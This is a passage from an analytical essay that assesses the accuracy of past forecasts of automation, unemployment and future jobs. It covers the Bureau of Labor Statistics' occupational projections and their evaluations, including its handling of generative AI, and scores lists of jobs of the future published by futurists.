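Atkinson writes that the fear of technological unemployment "has always been misplaced". This fits the American record well if it refers to lasting mass unemployment caused by machines. Schneider and Vipond likewise conclude that more jobs have appeared than disappeared over the past two hundred years.

It is not entirely fair to say the forecasters were wrong. Davis asked a question, Keynes expected the problem to pass, and Leontief and Duchin predicted no crisis. The Triple Revolution committee and Leontief in 1983 gave no date, so their long-run claims can't strictly be proved wrong. The committee's warning of social disorder also depended on the government rejecting its proposals. These qualifications are reasons to give the forecasts less credit, since a claim without a date is hard to test, but they don't make the forecasts wrong.

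Several of the alarms also came when unemployment was high. The American Interest notes that in the mid-century debate, people worried about leisure in good times and joblessness in slumps. A forecaster who starts from a peak in unemployment and extends the recent trend will usually be wrong, whatever the effect of machines. That is a good reason to distrust the method, but it is little evidence of what would happen if machines started replacing people much faster.

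The list is also short and unrepresentative. Leontief accounts for two of the seven entries, and people remember these forecasts partly because they were dramatic. A forecast of slightly higher unemployment in one industry would not have become famous, whether right or wrong. Counting well-known forecasts therefore can't give a reliable failure rate for pessimistic ones.

Average unemployment figures understated the hardship. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed, but the Commission found that 14.1 million had been out of work at some point that year, and that between a third and a half of the unemployed had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Factory employment peaked at more than 19 million in 1979, fell to about 17 million by 2000 and was below 13 million in 2019, partly because of imports. The American Interest points out that public debate had already moved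 on when automation began to hit industry hard after the recession of 1973–74.

Hunt and Hunt joked in 1986 that the "employment apocalypse" was always just ahead. They sensibly explained that it kept looking so close because the jobs a labour-saving machine will remove are much easier to identify than the ones a growing economy will create. The jobs at risk already exist and can be counted.

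## Official projections of occupations

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tries to project both the jobs a growing economy will add and the ones it will lose, by estimating employment in each of about 800 occupations ten years ahead. Students and career counsellors use the estimates to choose occupations, and state governments use them to plan training. BLS also compares its old projections with what happened and publishes the results, so the accuracy of these forecasts is better documented than that of any of the famous ones.

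### How BLS makes a projection

Until the mid-1960s, a BLS analyst worked out each occupation's outlook separately, usually by extending past figures or by linking the number of workers to the size of the population. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, describes how the agency then built one system for the whole economy. BLS has changed the data and the models since, but the order of work is much the same:

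1. **Labour force.** BLS takes the Census Bureau's population projections and estimates what share of each age, sex and racial group will work or look for work.
2. **Total output.** It assumes full employment in the final year, so that the only unemployed people are those between jobs, and estimates what the economy would then produce.
3. **Output by industry.** Analysts estimate what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers will buy. They then use an input-output table, the tool Leontief and Duchin used, to work out what each industry has to produce.
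4. **Employment by industry.** They divide each industry's output by the output they expect from an hour of work, which gives the labour it needs.
5. **Occupations.** They split each industry's jobs among occupations according to its staffing pattern, meaning the share of its jobs in each occupation. A survey of employers supplies the present pattern, and analysts adjust it where they expect technology or business practice to change it.

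The last step is a sum:

jobs in an occupation = total, over all industries, of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share of those jobs)

| Invented example | Jobs now | Jobs in ten years | Clerks' share now | Clerks' share in ten years | Clerks now | Clerks in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,000 | 1,300 | 10% | 8% | 100 | 104 |
| Insurers | 500 | 400 | 40% | 30% | 200 | 120 |
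| Total | 1,500 | 1,700 | | | 300 | 224 |

If the analysts had left both staffing patterns unchanged, they would have projected 290 clerks. Nearly all of the projected fall therefore depends on their judgement about how hospitals and insurers will organise office work.

A projection can be wrong because an industry's size or its staffing pattern changes unexpectedly. BLS separates these errors by recalculating an old projection with the actual industry sizes, then again with the actual staffing patterns. Its projection for 1995 overstated the number of roustabouts, who do manual work in oil and gas fields, by about 190%. The overstatement would have been 115% with the correct staffing patterns but only 38% with the correct industry sizes, so the main error was in the projected size of the oil industry. Across all occupations, however, *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*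 (Veneri 1997) found that staffing patterns were the biggest source of error, as in earlier evaluations.

### The fixed list

Every staffing pattern has a row for each occupation on the official list when BLS starts work. Analysts can raise or lower the figure in a row, but they can't add a row for an occupation that has no code yet. Leontief and Duchin's model had the same limit with 53 occupations, and it still applies with 800.

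BLS economists knew that new products and processes would change the jobs in each industry, and in *Tomorrow's Manpower Needs* (1969) they named technology among the main influences on the mix of occupations. But their method could show technology's effect only as more or fewer people in the occupations they already tracked.

New jobs still count toward the totals because a new job title usually falls under an existing occupation. When hospitals began hiring people to run MRI scanners, for example, the figures showed more radiologic technicians. A projection could be right about the number of radiologic technicians without containing any information about MRI.

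### The projections to 1975

BLS published its first projections for detailed occupations, covering 1964 to 1975, in 1966 as part of the National Commission's work on automation. BLS explained that 1975 stood for any year in the mid-1970s in which its assumptions about the economy held. They did not hold in 1975 itself, a recession year, but the projected total was still only about 3% too high.

Rosenthal compares the projections with what happened over the whole period from 1960:

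| Change in employment, 1960–75 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | +73% | +73% |
| Clerical | +51% | +57% |
| Service | +53% | +47% |
| Sales | +34% | +31% |
| Craft workers | +33% | +30% |
| Managers | +28% | +27% |
| Operators and labourers | +18% | +11% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −38% | −43% |
| All employment | +33% | +31% |

These forecasts were good, even allowing for the fact that BLS made them four years into the period they covered. Unlike any of the famous forecasters of the period, BLS also put numbers on the occupations that would grow. It was right about how fast the professional group would grow, but it had no way to predict that the group would include mental-health counselors and computer application engineers, two titles that entered the census index in 1970.

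Detailed occupations were harder to project. Because the official classification changed, BLS could later check only 76 of the 162. It projected the direction of change correctly for 64 of them, and 11 of the 12 misses were occupations that shrank when it had expected growth. Rosenthal notes in BLS's defense that it had projected growth of less than 10% for six of those 11, so its career guidance would not have called their prospects good.

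### Right direction, too little change

BLS found much the same strengths and weaknesses in its later evaluations. The average error in Rosenthal's figures is the average gap between projected and actual employment, as a percentage of actual employment, whether the projection was too high or too low. For example, if BLS projected 11,000 workers and the actual number was 10,000, the error was 10%.

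| Projection | Occupations projected | Occupations BLS could check | Right direction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1975 | 162 | 76 | 84% | 20.8% |
| 1970–80 | 160 | 64 | 78% | 22.4% |
| 1980–90 | 687 | 132 | 81% | 21.1% |
| 1984–95 | 500 | 348 | 72% | 24.0% |

Rosenthal concludes that accuracy did not improve, although BLS had more data and better models each time. Errors were much larger for small occupations, which matters for new work because it usually starts small. In the 1970–80 projections, errors averaged about 30% for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers and 10% for those with 600,000 or more.

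Most occupations grow when the workforce does, so predicting growth for every occupation would have been right about the direction of change almost as often as BLS was. In the 1970–80 set, 46 of the 64 occupations grew, so this rule would have been right for 72% of them, against 78% for BLS. In the 1984–95 set, it would have been right for 66%, against 72% for BLS.

The 1995 evaluation is typical. BLS correctly projected the direction of change for all nine major occupational groups, but it underestimated total job growth by more than 7 million jobs, projecting 15.0% when employment grew by 21.8%. Professional jobs grew by 36%, not the projected 21%. BLS expected the number of college teachers to fall by 14% because there would be fewer people of college age, but it rose by 12%, partly because colleges enrolled more older students. BLS correctly projected that the number of paralegals would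 roughly double.

In 1984, BLS correctly projected that word processors would reduce the use of typists, but it underestimated the reduction. Veneri found that BLS was generally reluctant to project losses. Employment fell in 117 of the 348 occupations, but BLS had projected a decline in only 37 of them.

Telephone operators were a similar case a decade earlier. BLS expected their number to grow slowly in the 1970s, but it fell, and the projection was 181,000 too high. *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* (Carey and Kasunic, 1982) attributes the error to staffing patterns, since telephone companies cut operators faster than analysts had expected. In the same decade, people were talking about a coming "cashless society". BLS projected growth for cashiers but still underestimated their number by 444,000, and it underestimated the number of bank tellers by more than 30%.

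A good result for one year can also be luck. BLS's projection for secretaries in 1995 was within about 1% of the actual number. For 1988–2000, BLS expected secretaries outside law and medicine to gain 385,000 jobs, but they lost 59,000. BLS attributes the loss to better office technology and to managers doing more of their own routine office work. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS Projections*, warn against judging a projection by a single final year, since a recession or another event peculiar to that year can cause much of the error. The warning is fair for totals, but it is less of an excuse for the error on secretaries, because office technology was not peculiar to 2000.

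### Bishop's criticism

The economist John Bishop and his colleague Shani Carter thought BLS could fix the cause of the understatement. In August 1981 the agency had projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would make up 28% of employment growth between 1978 and 1990, but by 1989 they had made up 52%. It had projected that factory operatives, labourers and service workers would account for 34% of the growth, but they accounted for 9%.

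In 1983 the academics Henry Levin and Russell Rumberger used BLS figures to argue that growth in the lowest-skilled jobs would far exceed growth in high-technology ones. In *The Deskilling vs Upskilling Debate*, Bishop and Carter (1990) blame the BLS projections for most of the error in that forecast. They argue that BLS analysts kept staffing patterns fixed unless they had evidence of change, and that forecasting a big change felt like "going out on a limb".

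BLS analysts also had a technical reason to assume that most staffing patterns would stay as they were. BLS had just switched to a new employer survey and had only one round of results for most states and industries, so the analysts had no trends to extend. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, argue that analysts should instead assume that recent trends will continue and depart from them only for a reason, because staffing patterns are seldom stable for ten years.

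One test extended the 1972–1980 trend in each major occupational group's share of employment to 1989. The average error was 6.5%, about half the BLS figure of 13%. This comparison favors the trend, which covered only the nine years from 1980, while BLS projected from 1978. To allow for the difference, each method can be compared with assuming that every group grew equally fast over the years it covered. BLS reduced the error by 37% relative to that assumption, and the trend reduced it by 52%. A more elaborate trend that allowed for unemployment reduced it by 38%, about the same as BLS. The size of the BLS error also depends on the data used. In the employer survey, there is no error for professional and technical jobs combined, but the error for managers is still large.

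The evidence that a simple rule would have been twice as good as BLS's projections is weak, but BLS clearly gained little from its extra work. Carey and Kasunic had already found a similar result for 1970–80, when a straight line through past employment came closer than BLS for 46 of 64 occupations. When they gave larger occupations more weight, BLS did slightly better, with an error of 14.1% against 15.1% for the straight line, because the straight line was sometimes very wrong.

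Bishop and Carter point out that their method of extending trends overestimated clerical jobs in the 1980s because it missed the effect of the microcomputer. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, too few to have changed the trend.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) largely accepted that it had been too cautious. In *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, Rosenthal (1992) calls the 1990 projections conservative and finds that BLS had expected too many occupations to grow at an average rate. BLS changed its procedures, and the number of occupations it projected to decline rose from 39 in the 1984–95 projections to 125 in the 1996–2006 projections.

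### The 2014–24 evaluation

BLS correctly projected whether occupational groups would grow or decline 86% of the time from 2014 to 2024, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. Of the 22 major groups, 18 grew, so projecting growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time.

BLS projected average growth of 6.5%, but actual growth was 12.9%. BLS attributes the difference partly to recovery and expansion after the 2007–09 recession and after the pandemic. This can explain only part of the difference, because the projection method assumes full employment in the final year and so should already have included a return to it.

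The main test compares each occupation's projected and actual share of all jobs, leaving out total job growth. It also compares the BLS projection with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share. Suppose an occupation has 2.0% of jobs in 2014, BLS projects 2.5% for 2024, and the actual share is 2.8%. BLS's error is 0.3 percentage points and the naive model's is 0.8. The score is the sum of these errors across all occupations, so lower is better.

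| Sum of differences in employment shares, 2014–24 | BLS | Naive model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 |

BLS projections put 9.8% of jobs in the wrong detailed occupation, compared with about 10.6% for a model that predicts no change. These figures are half the summed errors, because each misplaced job is counted twice, once in the occupation it is missing from and once in the occupation where it turns up. The difference is about 1.3 million jobs in an economy with 170 million. BLS was closer for 475 detailed occupations and the no-change model for 345, so BLS did better in 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

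Office support, production work, and health practitioners such as nurses accounted for nearly 90% of the gain at the level of major groups. Computers, factory automation and an ageing population had been changing those groups' shares for decades. BLS was less successful with computer and mathematical jobs. Their share moved by 0.62 percentage points and its projection was off by 0.45, so it presumably foresaw only about a quarter of the change.

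A model that holds every share constant is also easy to beat. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the agency compares its industry and labour force projections with a straight line through the previous ten years. It does not compare its occupational projections with the trend, although Bishop and Carter, and Carey and Kasunic, found that BLS's advantage was smallest against the trend.

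Maxim Massenkoff has since made that comparison over a much longer period. He used a language model to turn 80 years of BLS's written outlooks into numbers, according to *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Some of BLS's reasoning was shrewd, such as its 1974 warning that large shopping centres would reduce the number of deliveries truck drivers had to make, but some was not, such as its 1963 expectation that supersonic airliners would slow the growth of airline jobs. Occupations that BLS expected to grow strongly did grow more than the others, but its outlooks were not much better than a forecast based only on growth over the previous decade.

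Massenkoff takes this to mean that jobs usually disappear over decades, not years, so a job seeker could have learned most of what BLS knew by looking at which occupations had been growing. Past growth is a useful guide for existing occupations, but new ones have no previous decade to look at.

### Occupations whose codes changed

The US government periodically revises its list of occupations, most recently in 2010 and 2018, partly to make room for emerging ones. Each revision makes it harder to compare earlier projections with later counts. To evaluate its 2012–22 projections, BLS kept only the occupations whose old and new codes matched one to one. For 2014–24, it converted between the old and new codes by combining some occupations and splitting others according to their previous employment. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data.

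In a hypothetical example, BLS projects that an occupation will grow from 100,000 workers to 110,000. Midway through the decade, officials split off a new specialty, and in the final year 90,000 people work in the old occupation and 60,000 in the new one. If BLS drops occupations whose codes changed, the evaluation omits all 150,000 workers. If it adds the two occupations back together, the evaluation compares 150,000 workers with a projection of 110,000, an error of 27%. The second method is better because it includes the mistake, but only as an underestimate of the old occupation. It doesn't show that the old line of work shrank and a new one appeared.

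Dropping occupations from the evaluation probably made the projections look more accurate than they were, since an occupation is more likely to get a new code when its work is changing. Older evaluations left out an even larger share of occupations. BLS could check fewer than one in five for the 1980–90 projections.

Neither method can detect new titles within an occupation whose code stayed the same. Most titles in the census index are of this kind, so even a perfect evaluation of 800 occupations would miss most new work.

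### Data scientists

Data scientists, who use statistics and programming to find patterns in data, have one of the few recent new jobs to become a separate occupation on the official list. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, describes them as the most striking failure of the BLS method, which projected growth of 23% when actual growth was 553%.

The second figure is a poor measure of how many new jobs there were. O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives a BLS count of 168,900 data scientists in 2022, so a 553% rise would imply a starting figure of about 26,000. But BLS had no separate count of data scientists in the early 2010s. Even its projections for 2019–29 combined them with a residual category, as BLS's *Projected percent change, by selected computer and mathematical occupations, 2019–29* shows. The starting figure must therefore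 belong to some other category, and part of the increase is people who were reclassified without a change in their work. Business intelligence analysts, for example, now share an occupational code with data scientists, and companies employed them before "data scientist" was a common title.

BLS's own later figures give better support to the charge of underestimation. The agency projected that the number of data scientists would rise 35% between 2022 and 2032, from 168,900 to 228,200. By 2024 there were already 245,900, according to O\*NET OnLine, a rise of 46% in two years. Some of this increase may still come from employers moving staff into a fairly new category, but the comparison is much closer to like-for-like.

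BLS has kept projecting growth of roughly a third: 31% for the combined category in 2019–29, 35% for 2022–32, 34% for 2024–34 and 35% for 2025–35. These are among the highest figures it gives any occupation. They suggest that analysts recognise which occupations are growing fast but are unwilling to project how fast a new one can grow. Heppner claims more broadly that BLS has tended to understate changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two or three, and recommends that it publish ranges and justify any departure from an established trend.

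### Why BLS stays cautious

BLS adjusts its projections for a new technology only when it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend this practice with two cases. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were plainly about to replace film, so BLS projected a 23.6% fall in photographic process workers from 2004 to 2014 before the employment figures showed any decline. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving vehicles to replace truck drivers. BLS judged that regulation and safety concerns would slow adoption and made no adjustment. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

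Truck drivers are a good argument for caution, but photographic workers are a weaker one. The number of photographic workers fell from 86,300 to 28,800, or by 67%, nearly three times the projected rate. BLS projected too small a decline even though it was sure the number would fall and the technology was already in shops.

Machovec and colleagues also argue that a technology can change an occupation's tasks without changing the number of people in it, as smartphones seem to have done in many workplaces. BLS's study of occupations thought to be at risk from automation also found mostly gradual change. People use these projections to choose careers, so wrongly adjusting a staffing pattern could steer students away from good jobs. Leaving a pattern unchanged can also mislead them, as it did people who trained as secretaries in 1988.

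### AI in the projections

For the 2023–33 projections, BLS examined several occupations that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) seemed likely to affect. Its analysts based their judgements on what they knew in June 2024.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | AI makes software cheaper, which raises demand for it |
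| Personal financial advisors | +17.1% | Older clients with complex finances prefer a person |
| Database architects | +10.8% | Companies must reorganise their data to use AI |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | Lawyers still have to check AI's output and advise clients |
| All occupations | +4.0% | |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | AI estimates damage from photographs |
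| Auto damage appraisers | −9.2% | The same software works for cars |

BLS acknowledged that software developers' productivity might outrun demand but found "no clear evidence to support this conjecture". There was not much evidence for the opposite conclusion either, so BLS relied on the existing trend. Bishop and Carter's reasoning in the 1980s would have supported that default, but it is risky if AI affects programmers as the microcomputer affected clerks, because the trend for clerks did not hold once microcomputers arrived.

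BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released on 27 August 2026, projects that employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is an increase of 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. Health care and social assistance account for more than a third of the new jobs. Office and administrative jobs are projected to fall by 752,100, the largest loss of any major group, and BLS expects automation tools, including AI, to contribute. Nurse practitioner is projected to be the fastest-growing occupation, at 41%.

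BLS projects total employment by starting from the labour force and assuming that nearly everyone in it will find work. The 3.5% growth therefore mainly reflects slow growth in the number of people who want jobs, and isn't an estimate of AI's effect on employment. If AI doubled output per hour in every industry, projected output would double and the projected number of jobs would stay the same. The projections can't be evidence that AI won't cause unemployment, because they assume nearly full employment whatever AI does.

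AI could still shift jobs between industries if it raised productivity faster in some than in others. BLS says it has no data for estimating such differences, so it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

Analysts change individual staffing patterns because of AI. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of these changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services.

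Alongside the new projections, the agency released a table that rates each occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. The ratings combine five outside sources, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with in theory. The other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's and Microsoft's AI systems to do.

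BLS first converts each source into a ranking. Suppose the three theoretical sources place an occupation above 60%, 80% and 90% of the others, and the two usage sources place it above 40% and 70%. BLS takes the median of each set, 80% and 55%, and a program then sorts occupations into four groups by those two numbers. Because the inputs are rankings, the categories don't measure how much work AI can do. If AI became able to do twice as much of every occupation's work, the rankings would not change.

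The theoretical sources also describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five cover language but not images or video. BLS states that a high rating is not a forecast that employment will fall. The categories do not separate automation from augmentation, although new job titles were associated with augmentation, not automation, in Autor and colleagues' patent data.

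## Forecasts that named the jobs of the future

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't forecast which new occupations will last. Crosby explains in the Bureau's careers magazine that it is hard to tell a stable career from a passing fad. But since the early 1980s, futurists have published many lists of jobs that young people could expect to do by 2000 or 2030.

The career counsellor S. Norman Feingold was one of the best-known forecasters of new jobs. He co-wrote *Emerging careers* (Feingold and Miller, 1983), and in 1988 he told a reporter for the Los Angeles Times' *On the Job in 2001* to expect wellness consultants, lunar astronomers, robot trainers and ocean hotel managers. Wellness consultants are now common, and nobody works as an astronomer on the moon. Somebody was already managing an ocean hotel when he spoke, because a small undersea one had opened in Florida in 1986, though the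 job sounds as unlikely as lunar astronomer. Judging such forecasts by how plausible they sound is therefore unreliable, and a fixed procedure works better.

### Scoring a list from 1983

A fair score needs answers to these questions about each job:

1. Did anyone already do it when the forecaster named it? If so, the forecast was that the job would grow, not that it would appear.
2. Did a matching title later enter the census index or the government's official classification of occupations, and by what date? A match is doubtful if the official category mostly covers other work.
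3. How many people did the job by the forecast date, and how many did the forecaster expect?

The scorer also has to use a rule to choose which jobs to score, because someone could easily pick ten hits or ten misses from a long list.

Marvin Cetron, who ran a forecasting company in Virginia, described 21 "New Occupations for the 1990s" in a chapter of *The World of Work* (Didsbury, 1983). His list is unusually easy to score because it gives a number of jobs for each occupation. The table includes every other occupation on the list, beginning with the first. It uses the official classification of 2000 rather than the census index because the classification comes with headcounts. The headcounts are rounded Bureau figures for 2000.

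| Job named in 1983 | Jobs forecast | Already existed in 1983? | Closest official occupation in 2000 | Workers in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy technician | 650,000 | Yes | None (several older occupations) | – |
| Hazardous waste management technician | 300,000 | Yes | Hazardous materials removal workers | 37,000 |
| Industrial robot production technician | 800,000 | Yes, a few | Electro-mechanical technicians (doubtful) | 43,000 |
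| Genetic engineering technician | 250,000 | Yes, a few | Biological technicians (doubtful) | 41,000 |
| Bionic-medical technician | 200,000 | Partly | Medical appliance technicians (doubtful) | 13,000 |
| On-line emergency medical technician | 400,000 | Mostly | Emergency medical technicians and paramedics | 172,000 |
| Energy auditor | 180,000 | Yes | None | – |
| Dialysis technologist | 30,000 | Yes | None | – |
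| Positron emission tomography (PET) technician | 165,000 | Yes, a few | Nuclear medicine technologists (doubtful) | 18,000 |
| Computer-assisted graphics technician | 150,000 | Yes, a few | Multimedia artists and animators (doubtful) | 69,000 |
| Computerized vocational training technician | 300,000 | Yes, a few | None | – |

People were already doing nearly all of this work in 1983. Paramedics rode in ambulances, for example, and a 1978 law required power companies to offer customers energy audits. Cetron was naming small occupations that he expected to become large.

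His numbers were far too high. Each official category with a headcount had fewer than half the workers he forecast, even though most of the categories are broader than the jobs he named. He expected 165,000 people to work with PET scanners alone, but in 2000 there were only 18,000 nuclear medicine technologists of all kinds. He also forecast 800,000 robot technicians, which would have been about eight for each of the roughly 100,000 robots in American factories in 2000.

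Cetron forecast 150,000 computer-assisted graphics technicians. By 2000 most of the country's roughly 190,000 graphic designers worked on computers. It is doubtful whether they belong in his category, but if they do, his forecast was too low, which could reverse the verdict on it.

The totals were implausible even at the time. Seventeen of the 21 jobs had "technician" or "technologist" in their names, and together those 17 were forecast to employ 5.4 million people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1987) projected that the whole technician group would grow by 1.4 million, or 38%, between 1986 and 2000, which implies about 5.1 million technicians in 2000. Some of Cetron's technicians would have belonged to other groups, such as repair work, but it is still odd that the forecast had a few new specialties outnumbering the whole technician group.

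Cetron did better on pay. He expected robot technicians to average $24,000, or about $43,000 in 2002 dollars. The reference entry *Robotics Technician* gives a range of $30,400 to $50,500 for that year. He seems to have understood the work fairly well but badly misjudged how much of it there would be.

Other futurists of the period were much better at naming jobs that would shrink. *The Kids' Whole Future Catalog*, a 1982 children's book, warned that home computers would make travel agents and stockbrokers scarce and that electronic mail would cut jobs at the post office. Smithsonian Magazine's *Jobs of the Future* calls some of these warnings remarkably prescient, and the number of American travel agents fell by nearly half between 2000 and 2012. The children's book also advertised for a nasal technologist, a chef to cook insects in a space hotel, and shuttle pilots for weekend flights to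 the moon.

### A list for 2030

The British government paid for a more recent list as part of a campaign to interest the public in science. Talwar and Hancock (2010), in *The shape of jobs to come*, collected 110 possible jobs, partly by asking other futurists, and profiled 20 of them. They then surveyed 486 people in 58 countries about which of the 20 would be popular, well paid or good for the environment. The survey measured how attractive the jobs were, which is no guide to how likely they were to exist.

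Most of the profiles give a year in which the job might emerge as a profession. For seven of them, including virtual lawyer, personal brander and time broker, that year is 2010, when the report came out. Talwar (2018) reviewed the list in *From robocop coordinators to chief augmentation officers* and wrote that many of the jobs "are now real jobs". That was bound to be true, since by the report's own dates over a third of the jobs were emerging as it was published.

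The eight jobs dated 2015 are a better test, and the results are mixed. Vertical farmers now grow crops indoors on stacked shelves, though several of the biggest companies have gone bankrupt. Another entry was "space pilots, architects and tour guides". Private companies that have carried paying passengers on spaceflights since 2021 employ pilots, but nobody makes a living as a tour guide in space. Social workers for people harmed by social networks have not become a separate profession, although ordinary social workers and therapists often see such people.

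Talwar and Hancock predicted that quarantine enforcer would become a job in 2030, and survey respondents picked it as the least popular career. When a pandemic came in 2020, governments did need people to guard quarantined buildings, but they used police officers, soldiers and security guards. The forecast correctly anticipated the task but not which occupations would do it. Forecasts of named jobs probably often fail this way, because giving a new task to people in existing jobs is usually easier than creating a profession.

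None of the 20 jobs has its own category in the 2018 American occupational classification. That is a hard test for jobs that may have only a few hundred workers, and Talwar and Hancock presented them as possibilities. But the report gave no probabilities, so readers who wanted career advice could not tell from it which jobs were likely.

### How strict to be

Cetron's score depends almost entirely on what counts as a hit. At least ten of the eleven jobs in the table pass if the only requirement is that somebody did the work in 2000. Two pass if the job must have a clear match in the official classification, and none pass if it also had to be new in 1983.

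Reviewers of futurists have run into the same problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu scored a published list of Kurzweil's predictions as written and got 7%. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarises two other reviews of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of those for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. These assessments used different sets of predictions, which explains only part of the gap.

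Strict scoring lowers some forecasters' results less than others'. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions about software in 2004. Luu scores them 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading and 7 or 8 with credit for being roughly right. Yegge loses less under strict scoring because most of his misses were near misses.

Which predictions are counted also matters. Karnofsky asked a research firm to score predictions that three science fiction writers had made in their non-fiction, counting only those for 30 or more years ahead. The firm also rated how difficult each prediction was.

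| Share correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Predictions about what technology could do | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Difficult predictions | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Isaac Asimov's record looks mediocre or excellent depending on which predictions are counted. He scores 83% on difficult technical predictions with a definite date, but that is five out of six. Robert Heinlein's record is much weaker once the easy predictions are excluded, which suggests that lists of future jobs need a difficulty rating too. Nuclear medicine technologist, another of the 21 jobs on Cetron's list, should count for little because anyone who visited a large hospital in 1983 could have named it.

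Karnofsky concludes that the writers did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person would, while Luu thinks futurists' records are mostly terrible. They looked at different people. Luu also holds forecasters to what they wrote, while Karnofsky cares more about whether they were sometimes right about something that wasn't obvious. Both think past forecasters were overconfident.

Luu also describes two habits that inflate futurists' reputations. One is making predictions vague enough to claim almost anything as a hit. The other is making hundreds of predictions and counting only the successes, so that someone with 20 hits in 500 can still seem prescient. Long lists of future jobs make both habits easy. Gizmodo's *47 Futuristic Jobs You Were Supposed To Have By Now* (2013) revisits a sample of jobs from *The Omni Future Almanac* (1982). It finds a few that were rare in 1982 and fairly common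 by 2013, such as computer games programmer, along with many misses and some that nobody can score, such as "microwave marketer".

The Omni list also includes an "artificial intelligence scientist", which is close to "Artificial intelligence specialist", a title the Census Bureau added eighteen years later, in 2000. Universities had employed artificial intelligence researchers since the 1950s, so the almanac was early only in expecting the job to become common.

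### Programmers and systems analysts

Computing is the best evidence that forecasters can name future jobs. Time's *Jobs for Tomorrow* listed 15 promising occupations for the 1970s, including computer programmer and systems analyst (someone who works out how an organisation should use its computers). In 2000 the United States had about 585,000 programmers and 431,000 systems analysts, so a student who took the advice did well. The list also recommended oceanographer, repairman and salesman, and not all of its recommendations were as good.

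Neither computing job was new. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966), businesses had used computers for data processing since 1951, and by mid-1965 they and the government had installed about 25,000. The value of computing equipment shipped roughly tripled from 1959 to 1964, and thousands more machines were on order. The Bureau expected automation to make programmers, engineers and technical planners more important.

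The Census Bureau also added "Univac operator" to its index in 1960 and "Computer application engineer" in 1970. The 1970 census was the first to count programmers and systems analysts as separate detailed occupations. Anyone who recommended programming in the late 1960s was therefore extrapolating from a job that tens of thousands of people already did.

A forecaster with real foresight would have named the programmer in the mid-1940s, when engineers were building the first electronic computers. The Bureau wrote in 1966 that people had not generally anticipated the computer's wide uses when it was invented. The forecasters of the 1960s also missed later computer jobs. They expected more programmers but did not list web designers or network administrators, because the web did not exist and there were hardly any networks.

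Cetron's chapter listed 21 new occupations alongside a table forecasting growth to 1990 in established jobs, including 112% for systems analysts and 77% for programmers. Those two forecasts look sensible, since both occupations did grow fast in the 1980s. His forecast of robot technicians was also an extrapolation, but from a few thousand robots, most of them in a handful of industries. Computers were already used in insurance, banking, aircraft manufacturing and government by 1965. A forecaster could have taken that range of industries as a clue that computer jobs were more likely to grow, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

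Some people thought the search for new occupations was a distraction. In *The 'New and Emerging' Occupations Are Neither* (Education Week, 1983), a labour economist pointed out that two out of three job openings replace somebody who has left. Only a third come from growth, and only a small part of those are in new occupations. The economist advised looking for future jobs in occupations that already had many jobs, beginning with secretaries and stenographers, who topped the official list of openings for 1978–90.

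This was good advice for most school leavers, since even in the 2010s the great majority of workers held job titles that existed before 1970. But employers soon needed far fewer secretaries and stenographers, so many openings in an occupation did not guarantee a long career in it.

### Jobs that "don't exist yet"

The most repeated forecast of this kind is that the ten jobs most in demand in 2010 had not existed in 2004, though it doesn't name any of them. It appears in "Shift Happens", a presentation by the American teacher Karl Fisch that Scott McLeod turned into a popular online video in 2007.

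Doxtdator (2017), in *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"*, found that Fisch got the claim from the education writer Ian Jukes, who had written it down during a speech by Richard Riley, a former US Secretary of Education, at a conference in South Carolina in August 2006. Doxtdator also found older versions. Bill Clinton told young people something similar in 1996. In October 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the insurance executive Devereux Josephs told a conference on high schools that "our young people will fill many jobs that do not now exist".

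Josephs was right, but predicting "many" new jobs is very safe. The version in the video sounds more precise because it has dates and a number, but it can't be scored as written. It doesn't list the ten jobs, and "in demand" could mean the fastest growth, the most openings or the hardest vacancies to fill. If it meant the most openings, the claim was false, because employers in 2010 were mainly looking for cashiers, shop assistants, waiters and nurses.

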